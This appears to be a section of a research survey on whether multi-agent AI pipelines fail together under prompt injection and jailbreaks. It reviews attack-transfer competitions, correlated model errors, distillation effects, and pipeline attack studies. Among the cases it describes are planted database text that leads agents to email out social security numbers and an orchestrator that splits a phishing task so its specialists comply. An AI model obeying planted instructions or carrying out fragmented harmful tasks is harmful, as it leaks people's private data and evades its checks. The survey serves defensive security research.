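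Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Zou and colleagues concluded that related models share weaknesses and warned of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems". One attack template, for example, succeeded in 45 to 58% of scenarios on three Google models, but in 33% on a Cohere model and a Meta model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the challenge, Zou said that overall 15 to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model.

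These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the family pattern. The 2026 results are consistent with that pattern but don't prove it. Apart from attacks that had beaten Opus itself, only those that had beaten Sonnet 4.5, also made by Anthropic, worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also among the most robust models, so attacks that beat it might have transferred well regardless of developer. If the pattern still holds, a developer's smaller model is a weak choice for checking its larger one, because it may share the larger model's weaknesses and be easier to attack.

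Models from one developer can still differ a lot in how well they resist attacks. In the 2026 re-runs, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week challenge against production agent harnesses, the software that turns a model into a working agent. This challenge should be more realistic than isolated scenarios.

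Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the 2025 attacks by the time it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It had switched to a benchmark from the first-quarter round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with all models using extended reasoning. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

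Large differences in strength therefore persist when models reason before acting, and they also exist among models that developers recommend using together. OpenAI's sample setup assigns code review and documentation checks to the lighter GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, for which Anthropic's figures are 30.4% and 43.9%. A reviewer that is easier to fool than the main model can still catch some of that model's mistakes, but it is a poor defence against planted text.

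The results for repeated attempts also show that failures cluster. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would succeed within 15 tries about 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20%. Sol's failures were evidently concentrated in some scenarios. Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that such concentration makes two copies fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

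The benchmark's results can't be used to update the table for two-agent chains, however, because they rate models one at a time and don't include which pairs fail on the same attacks. The organisers chose attacks that transfer well, so the results also don't measure how often an ordinary attack transfers.

### A different prompt or a different kind of check

The 2026 transfer test compared models without varying the prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate test of a prompt's effect, in which Reflection exposed 11 models to one fixed planted message, with and without a short policy telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data, not instructions. On one of the two test sets, the policy reduced the attack success rate from 32.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T.

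Suppose two copies of GPT-OSS-120B read the same material, and only the second has the policy. The second copy fails 5.2% of the time, so both can fail together at most that often. This means that at most 16% of the attacks that beat the first copy would also beat the second. That is far below the 50% re-run rates in the competition, although the attacks were different. Changing the prompt can therefore stop an attack even when the model stays the same.

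But a developer who knew that the policy worked would give it to both copies, so the gain comes from a better prompt, not from using two different ones. Reflection also cautions that the test covers a single fixed message and doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the policy.

Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, are a check that doesn't require another agent. In coding tests with an automated attacker, they reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.0% to 2.1%. They made little difference for Claude Mythos 5, where the rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%.

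Adding a classifier that blocks dangerous actions appears to help much more. In browser tests, professional red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with no safeguards, but in only 0.08% (one of 1,290) with both the probes and the classifier on. Anthropic says that the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. The published rates can't confirm this, since they don't include how often each layer fails alone. Unlike a second reader of the planted text, though, the classifier judges the action the agent is about to take, which the attacker can't disguise as easily as a passage in a file.

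## Measurements across many models: how different are different models?

The benefit of adding a second model depends on how much it actually differs from the first. The competitions tested this on only a couple of dozen models, with attacks that had already worked once. There is far more data on ordinary mistakes, because public leaderboards store each model's answer to every question.

### Sharing wrong answers

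Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards. The one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which accounts for most of the agreement between two accurate models.

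When two models both missed a question on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, so a developer who paired them for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

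This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint failure rate. It is relevant to the danger that Gradient Institute describes in its bridge comparison, which is that a shared mistake looks like confirmation.

Kim and colleagues also tested which characteristics predict higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This complicates the design of agent chains, because the competition results favour a strong second model, but the ordinary mistakes of strong models overlap most.

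A similar trend appears with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define chance-adjusted similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, they exceed chance by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a κ of about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as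 their accuracy predicts, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Excluding pairs from the same developer rules out the simplest explanation, that a company's models resemble each other because one was built from another, but the trend could still come from one company training on another's outputs. It was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which is the kind agents use.

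Both studies date from 2025, so their models are well behind today's, and both rely on multiple-choice questions. Some of the shared errors may also come from the tests. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to being right and so attract better models. A mistake in the answer key would also produce shared errors, because every model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong.

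Shared mistakes also make one model a worse judge of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. Kim and colleagues explain that a grader with the same false belief as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as right. A sceptical subagent that checks an order only against what it already knows will have the same problem, which using a different developer's model reduces but does not remove.

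In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, using a mix of models greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected by every employer, but the share stayed far above what independent choices would produce. Twenty employers fill the same job, and each uses a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If all use the same model, they pick the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If they chose independently, only about 0.3% would get none. With a different model for each employer, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't all error.

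### What a panel of models is worth

Researchers often express the correlation between models' errors as an effective number of independent models. If k models have errors of the same size and each pair of errors correlates at ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many models are added.

| Errors compared | Correlation | Answers in the panel | Worth in independent answers |
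|---|---|---|---|
| Rough numerical estimates, same model | 0.906 | 30 | 1.10 |
| Rough numerical estimates, different models | 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Forecasts from three developers' models | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Verdicts of nine different model judges | 0.391 | 9 | 2.18 |

The top two rows, from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), give the most direct comparison between copies and alternatives. Small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude or so. Thirty answers from one model are worth little more than one, and thirty from different models are worth more, but still less than two. The study also supports the assumption behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula that two runs on the same input differ only by chance. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the researchers found practically no correlation between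 the remaining errors of two answers from one model.

The judges in the bottom row come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would be less than one.

Retraining the same base model is less effective at avoiding shared errors than choosing a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of two judges built from one Qwen model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If two checks each failed 5% of the time, they would fail together about 2% of the time at the retrained model's correlation, 1.4% at the average for different models, and 0.25% if their errors were independent.

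The forecasting figure needs more caution. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers were probably in the training data. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the usual formula gives 1.2.

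But part of the 0.77 correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered every question with 50%, give or take a small random amount, would both be too low by about half each time the event happened and too high by about half each time it didn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, although they have nothing in common except not knowing the answers. A better sign of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

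### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen more recent models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor performance to correlated errors, and the arithmetic supports this. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, and a vote among fifteen independent models with that accuracy would get roughly 98% of the questions right. The mix of models also mattered, since eleven of the fifteen scored below the vote and two of those scored below 0.6. A vote among the four strongest might have done better than any of them alone, and would be a fairer test of whether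 diversity helps when all the models are good.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if fifteen people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

They also found that models clustered by ability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But their measure counts correct answers as agreement, so two strong models will look alike even if their mistakes don't overlap. Goel and colleagues designed their adjustment to remove this effect. The clusters therefore don't show that sharing a developer is harmless.

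Two of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the models had not been given. One of the fifteen models got one of them right, and none got the other. The remedy for these questions is to give the models the document, because a sixteenth model without it would also have to guess.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Attack transfer rates describe pairs of models, so they don't show how many different attacks someone would need to break most of a larger group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this called Systemic Adversarial Robustness. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

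Suppose a pool has four models, A, B, C and D, and there are three attack texts. Text 1 breaks A and B, text 2 breaks C and D, and text 3 breaks B and C. Texts 1 and 2 together break the whole pool, so its score is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking half the pool takes only one text, which gives 0.25. The whole-pool score would be 0.25 for four identical copies, because any text that breaks one breaks them all, and 1 for four models that each needed their own attack.

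Nobody has a complete list of the attacks that work on real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the score with a greedy search:

1. Search for a single text that breaks as many of the models as possible.
2. Keep that text and set aside the models it breaks.
3. Search again, aiming only at the models that remain.
4. If a joint search breaks nothing, attack one remaining model by itself, and drop it if that fails too.
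5. Stop once enough of the pool has fallen, and divide the number of texts by the number of models.

The search can overestimate how many texts it takes to break every model. In the toy case, every text breaks two models, so step 1 might return text 3. That leaves A and D, which no single text breaks, so the search also needs texts 1 and 2. The estimate is then 3/4, but the true score is 2/4. The search may also miss attacks that exist, and both errors make a pool look more robust than it is.

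The main experiment tests the effect of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured a pool of six models (five Qwen and one Llama) and a pool of eight models from five developers. They repeated the measurements after every model had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6 (listed as Opus 4.5 in the paper's appendix). The table shows the mean number of attacks needed to break the whole pool for one harmful request.

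| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Even the original models had a good deal in common, since breaking all six took little more than three attacks, and breaking half of them took 1.2. Training on the same teachers then reduced the number of attacks needed in both pools. Each teacher's contribution is hard to predict. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the drop in the pool of eight, and Opus for nearly all of it in the pool of six.

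A lower count doesn't have to mean that the models have become more alike. Extra training can make a model less likely to refuse, and a pool of individually weaker models takes fewer attacks to break even if their weaknesses are unrelated. The paper adds to this effect by counting a model that complies with the plain harmful request as broken without any attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues partly address this with a separate pool of ten small models, where the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. The gap suggests that the models did become more alike, but the two measures need not move in proportion. In a better-controlled result, for twenty handwritten-digit classifiers all trained on one teacher's labels, the number of attacks needed fell substantially while individual attack success barely changed.

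These language models are small or mid-sized, with up to 32 billion parameters in the pool of six, and they answered without extended reasoning. The attacks used for the table are jailbreaks rather than instructions planted in a file. Each is a string of about 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) added to the end of a harmful request. A program optimised the strings using the output probabilities of every model in the pool, which an attacker can't do with most commercial models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend for prompts that another model rewrites in ordinary language, which are closer to what an agent would encounter.

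For a chain of two agents that both read the same text, the measure is whether any single text breaks both. A pool that needs more attacks is more likely to contain a pair with no such text, but an average over the pool can't identify that pair.

### Common teachers and common ancestors

Distillation of this kind is also common outside experiments. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found publicly shared versions of five developers' open models that had been trained on text attributed to Claude. An orchestrator from one company and a subagent from another may therefore have learned from the same model's outputs.

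Some traits pass between models through text that appears unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A student model trained on the numbers still picked up the preference. The effect didn't appear between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that it depends on the models sharing the same starting weights.

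*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a family of small research models, and found that common ancestry greatly helps a preference pass from teacher to student but isn't necessary. When the teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Developers increasingly train students on the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities instead of its text, and with that method a common ancestor no longer gave a consistent advantage.

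Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and reports that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in a model with 160 million parameters when all the weights were adjusted. Both studies tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are very different from a weakness for planted instructions. The narrower practical lesson is that a checker fine-tuned from the orchestrator's own base model, or trained on the orchestrator's outputs, is the kind of "different" model most likely to have inherited something from the orchestrator.

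### From shared errors to shared weaknesses

The similarity between two models gives some indication of whether attacks will transfer between them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared how similarly 20 open-weight models represent text internally, and tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on all of them. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer. High similarity is therefore a good reason to expect attacks to transfer, but low similarity is only weak evidence that they won't.

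Overlap in exam mistakes is an even less direct measure of shared vulnerability to attacks, because it leaves out how hard each model is to fool. In the competitions, attacks that had beaten GPT-5 rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5, because Opus resisted nearly everything, although the trend with accuracy would suggest that two leading models make a bad pair. An attacker can also deliberately choose an input that exploits a weakness ordinary test questions never touch.

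Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give an example of that last problem in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. One safeguard they tested was a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attacker's search had moved them into the range that the detector classifies as harmless.

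Attack data can also mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers often attack each defence separately, with prompts tailored to it, and then check whether the same harmful requests got through. This measures whether two defences are weak on the same topics, but not whether one prompt gets past both, which is what matters when two agents read the same file. It also doesn't predict how well an attacker would do against the whole system.

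They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked each one with the same 100 harmful requests. Requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past another. But when they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguard, the successes in the two runs correlated at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that. Some requests are easier to get answered regardless of the safeguard. A high correlation between two models' failures is therefore not enough to prove that they share a blind spot. The right comparison is with two runs against one model, which the competition's re-run rates provide.

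Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked all seven safeguards together. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than they had estimated from testing the safeguards one at a time. Measuring the joint failure rate of an orchestrator and its subagent will probably require attacking them together as a working system.

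## Attack experiments on pipelines that run on one model

Several research groups have attacked whole multi-agent systems instead of testing one model at a time. Most of these experiments use a single model for every role, so they come close to testing same-model chains directly. But when a checker in such a system approves something it should have stopped, the result alone isn't enough to determine why.

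A checker can miss a problem because it is blind or because it is trusting. A blind checker has the information it needs but doesn't recognise the problem, perhaps because its training left it with the same weakness as the agent it is checking. A trusting checker would recognise the problem if it saw it, but accepts the message because of who sent it or because it has nothing to compare it with. In the contracts folder example, a mail agent is blind if it reads the planted file and still sends out the customer list, and trusting if it sees only the orchestrator's bland order to copy in an extra address and obeys it. Running the checker on a different model may help if the checker is blind, but probably not if it is trusting.

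An experimenter can separate the effect of the checker's model from the effect of what it reads by changing one and keeping the other the same. Few experimenters have done this.

### A critic on the planner's model

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) makes the most direct claim that same-model checkers are blind. Its pipeline has three agents on one model. A planner turns the user's goal into a list of steps, an executor carries them out with simulated tools, and a critic labels the result as aligned with the goal, drifted or unsafe. The attacker can add one passage, disguised as a retrieved document or a tool's output, to what the planner reads. Depending on the attack, the passage replaces the user's goal, demands an extra first step, supplies false facts or gives the planner a different role.

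Wang ran 3,479 episodes with nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, o1, Grok-3, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick. The tasks were a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. Three of the measures matter most here:

- StepShift is how much the attack changes the plan. It counts the edits that separate the attacked plan from an unattacked one and divides by the length of the longer plan, so 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.
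- Stealth is the share of attacked plans that the critic labels aligned.
- The attack success rate is the share that the critic labels drifted or unsafe, so it always equals one minus stealth. This is not the usual meaning of the term.

The main evidence comes from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. For each type of attack, the critic flagged at most 5% of the attacked GPT-4o plans and none of the Llama plans. Yet the average StepShift was 0.45 to 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.69 to 0.77 for Llama. Wang also had two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, rate from 0 to 1 how well the plans matched the goals. Unattacked plans scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. Wang calls this a correlated-agent blind spot and concludes that redundancy on one model "provides no protection against planning-phase attacks".

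The ratings are better evidence of harm than StepShift, because plans also vary from run to run without any attack. GPT-4o's medical plans had a StepShift of 0.40 without an attack and 0.39 under the role attack. The critics also scored each plan's deviation from the goal, and for these two models the scores were close to zero, so where the critics drew the line between aligned and drifted doesn't fully explain their leniency. They do seem to have missed real changes, but it is much less clear that they missed them because they shared the planner's weights.

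### Were the critics blind?

The GPT-5 results are hard to reconcile with the general conclusion. GPT-5's critic flagged 68% of attacked plans. The rate ranged from 40% when the passage supplied false facts to 90% when it replaced the goal. By Wang's definition, the 68% means that GPT-5's critic caught the most attacks of the nine models' critics, but Wang presents it as the highest attack success rate and as evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable.

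Some of those catches were probably luck, because the same critic also flagged about 18% of unattacked plans on average, and 52% of the unattacked travel plans. Qwen-Plus is a cleaner counterexample, because its critic flagged 57% of attacked plans and no unattacked ones. When Wang removed the critic, the reported attack success rate was 100% for every model. That rate can't be the share of plans a critic flagged, since there was no critic, so the measure must have been defined differently between experiments.

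The Llama results also count against the explanation. Wang writes that neither judge shared a model with the attacked pipelines, but one judge was Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind one of the two pipelines. Its ratings also dropped, and they correlated at 0.94 with DeepSeek's. So the same model approved the plans as the critic but rated them lower as a judge. Shared weights can't explain that change, because the weights were the same in both roles. It could be due to the different instructions or to the executor's outputs, which only the critic read.

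In Wang's formal description, the critic reads the goal, the plan and the executor's outputs, but not the planted passage, so the passage can affect it only through the plan. This weakens Wang's argument that one passage biases both agents through their common weights, because a shared weakness for the passage's wording would matter much less to an agent that never reads it.

GPT-4o fits the claim better, because it also missed nearly everything when Wang asked it to critique its own plans. But it could be a lenient critic of any model's plans. Wang could have tested this by having GPT-4o critique the attacked plans from GPT-5, and GPT-5 critique those from GPT-4o, but no run changed only the critic's model. If GPT-4o approved GPT-5's bad plans as readily as its own, the cause would be weak criticism in general rather than a weakness it shares with the planner.

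### A reference planner on another model

Wang compared several ways of detecting attacked plans. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four attack types, from the paper's appendix.

| Check | Runs on | GPT-4o plans flagged | Llama-3.3-70B plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in the pipeline | Same model | 0–5% | 0% |
| Safety check of each step | Same model | 0–50% | 0% |
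| Self-critique of the plan | Same model | 0–10% | 30–100% |
| Comparison of each step with the goal | Same model | 12–75% | 2–23% |
| Reference planner | Different model | 43–89% | 80–100% |

The self-critique row contradicts the main text, where Wang reports that self-critique caught nothing on either model. In that row, self-critique on Llama caught every plan with a replaced goal, 85% of those with an extra first step, 40% of those with false facts and 30% of those with a changed role. These rates come from only 20 plans per type of attack, but all are well above zero. The Llama critic, which approved everything, differs from the Llama self-critique mainly in what the model was asked to do, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the prompts.

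The reference planner receives the user's goal without the planted passage and writes its own plan. Software then flags the original plan if the edit distance between the two plans exceeds 0.4. Wang credits the higher detection rates to the change of model, but the new setup also gives the planner a clean context and replaces judgement with a comparison of plans. A second GPT-4o planner with a clean context would have isolated the effect of the model, but no run included one. It might have done about as well, because a planner that never sees the passage can't follow it, whatever model it runs on. The higher detection rates could therefore come from giving the reference planner separate access to the user's original goal.

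The detection rates also mean little without a false-alarm rate, which Wang doesn't report for the reference planner. DeepSeek-R1's StepShift was 0.00 for every attack, so the attacks hadn't changed its plans, yet the reference planner flagged all of them. It would presumably have flagged the same plans without an attack. Two competent planners can easily break a job into different steps, and an edit distance can't distinguish that from sabotage. Some of the 80 to 100% detection rate on Llama may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between planners.

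Wang nevertheless counts the R1 alarms as detections, and reports that the goal comparison and the reference planner together beat the older checks in 15 of 16 combinations of model and attack. The appendix table shows this in 11, and four of those are the R1 combinations, where no attack had changed the plans.

R1's perfect record is odd because its plans were identical in every run, with or without an attack, even though the planner's output was partly random and all the other models' plans varied. The software may have failed to read R1's answers and stored the same empty or default plan each time. If so, the result would not show whether reasoning protects a planner.

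### A leak that needs three agents

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested an orchestrator with two subagents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends email. The database has a public table and a private table of social security numbers, which the system opens only for privileged users. The attacker plants a passage in the public table and waits for a privileged user to ask something ordinary, such as which department an employee works in. The leak then takes four steps:

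1. The database agent reads the passage and looks up the private numbers.
2. It reports them to the orchestrator with a request to send them to a certain address.
3. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent.
4. The email agent sends the numbers.

A run counts as a leak only if the numbers reach the attacker's address, so all three agents must comply. This measures whether the agents in a working system fail together, whereas a transfer rate compares two models tested separately.

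In the main experiment, five models each completed 3,000 runs, with the same model filling all three roles in every run. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once every 4 to 9 runs, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once every 9 to 20 runs, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

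These results can't separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared trust, because the agents in these experiments always shared both. But Naik and colleagues also combined the most and least vulnerable models.

| Orchestrator | Both subagents | Runs per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 4–9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1-mini | 6–16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two of six conditions, no leaks in the other four |
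| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

Replacing the GPT-4.1-mini orchestrator with Sonnet 4 reduced the average leak rate from about 16% to about 11%, while replacing the subagents instead reduced it to about 0.3%. Both mixed systems contain the same two models, so the benefit depended almost entirely on which model read the planted passage.

Naik and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the Sonnet orchestrator had no direct sign of an attack. When Sonnet 4 was the database agent and read such instructions itself, it regularly identified them as suspicious. Sonnet 4 could therefore recognize the attack, but as orchestrator it trusted the instruction because it arrived in another agent's report. The paper doesn't include figures on how often the paraphrasing happened. Letting the Sonnet orchestrator also read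 the database entry would have tested their explanation properly.

Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on what the attacker wanted. In systems without an email agent, the planted passage contained a request to copy the private numbers into the public table instead. Sonnet 4 did this about once every 9 to 15 runs when the attacker knew the database's layout, although the passages were otherwise almost the same as the ones it had resisted. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training covered suspicious emails but not this kind of copying. A same-model chain can look very secure against one harmful action and still be fairly easy to push into another.

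The copying tests also compare a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator on the same model. When the attacker knew the layout, adding the orchestrator made the attack succeed in fewer runs in 12 of 15 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but there is no sign that the orchestrator protected against the attack. It could do little to stop the copying, since the database agent could copy the numbers before reporting back. A second agent on any model would have had the same problem.

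### Splitting up a harmful task

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in every role and varies how the agents divide the work. The attacker is the user, who asks for something harmful, so the experiments test misuse rather than attacks through planted text. Hagag and colleagues adapted 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful desktop tasks from three existing benchmarks. None of their prompts contained safety instructions, so any refusal had to come from the model's training.

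GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks when working alone. An orchestrator with one executor completed 3 to 5%, depending on how the two agents worked together. An orchestrator with two specialists, each limited to certain browser actions, completed 38%. With three specialists, the team completed 27%, and with four it completed 31%. Specialists see only the instruction the orchestrator writes for them. In one example, the single agent refused to write a phishing email, but the team sent it after the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the fields and another to click a button.

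Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to fragmentation, which leaves each specialist with a harmless-looking piece of the task. This explains why specialists rarely objected, but not why the orchestrator became more compliant, since it read the whole request. GPT-4o refused 75% of the browser tasks during planning when it worked alone, 90 to 94% when it wrote a plan for one executor, and only 40 to 45% when it directed specialists. The weights and the request were the same each time, so the role alone changed the refusal rate by about 50 percentage points. Giving copies of a model different roles can therefore make them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

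The later agents' behaviour is more informative about same-model checks. In the teams with specialists, these are the shares of tasks that got past GPT-4o's planning stage and that GPT-4o then refused during execution:

| Type of task | Refused after getting past planning |
|---|---|
| Browser tasks | 3–9% |
| Malicious code | 42–45% |

The second figure is clear evidence that another copy can add some protection. The copies had identical weights, yet they stopped over two-fifths of the malicious code that planning had let through. The difference is probably due to how easily the harm can be recognised from the instruction alone. An instruction to write a program that floods a network is recognisably harmful without its context, but an instruction to click a button isn't. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone can't establish this. The refusals didn't make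 the teams safer than a single agent, because the orchestrators had let through so much more. GPT-4o completed 9.4% of the malicious coding tasks alone and 17.5 to 25.6% in teams with specialists.

Giving the agents more context didn't fix the problem by itself. When Hagag and colleagues let all the agents see each other's actions and reasoning, the four-specialist browser team completed 33% of the harmful tasks, up from 31% without that access, and refusals during execution stayed at 2% of all tasks. The specialists were told in their prompts to carry out instructions and were never asked to check anything.

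The results still depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any team and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists. The experiment shows that trust and division of labour can cause large failures without any change in the model's weights. Because every team ran on one model, it doesn't show how a specialist from another developer would have changed the results.

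### Comparing one same-model pipeline with another

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, tested systems in which one model filled every role. With GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 8% of the time under a central orchestrator, 38% when agents chose whom to hand the task to, and 50% when they took turns in a fixed order. Few of the failed attacks under the orchestrator were stopped by a refusal. Agents refused in only 2% of runs, while in 90% the attack failed without any refusal. A low attack success rate in a multi-agent system can therefore result from mistakes or missed steps rather than a working check.

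Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, instead changed the model and kept the layout fixed. Their pipeline had ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a final validator, all running on the same model, which was GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Planted instructions succeeded 61 to 72% of the time, and the other three types of attack succeeded 76 to 86% of the time. After a successful attack, the pipeline recovered at most 22% of the time. Because the three models gave similar results, Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture, where agents accept each other's messages without verifying them.

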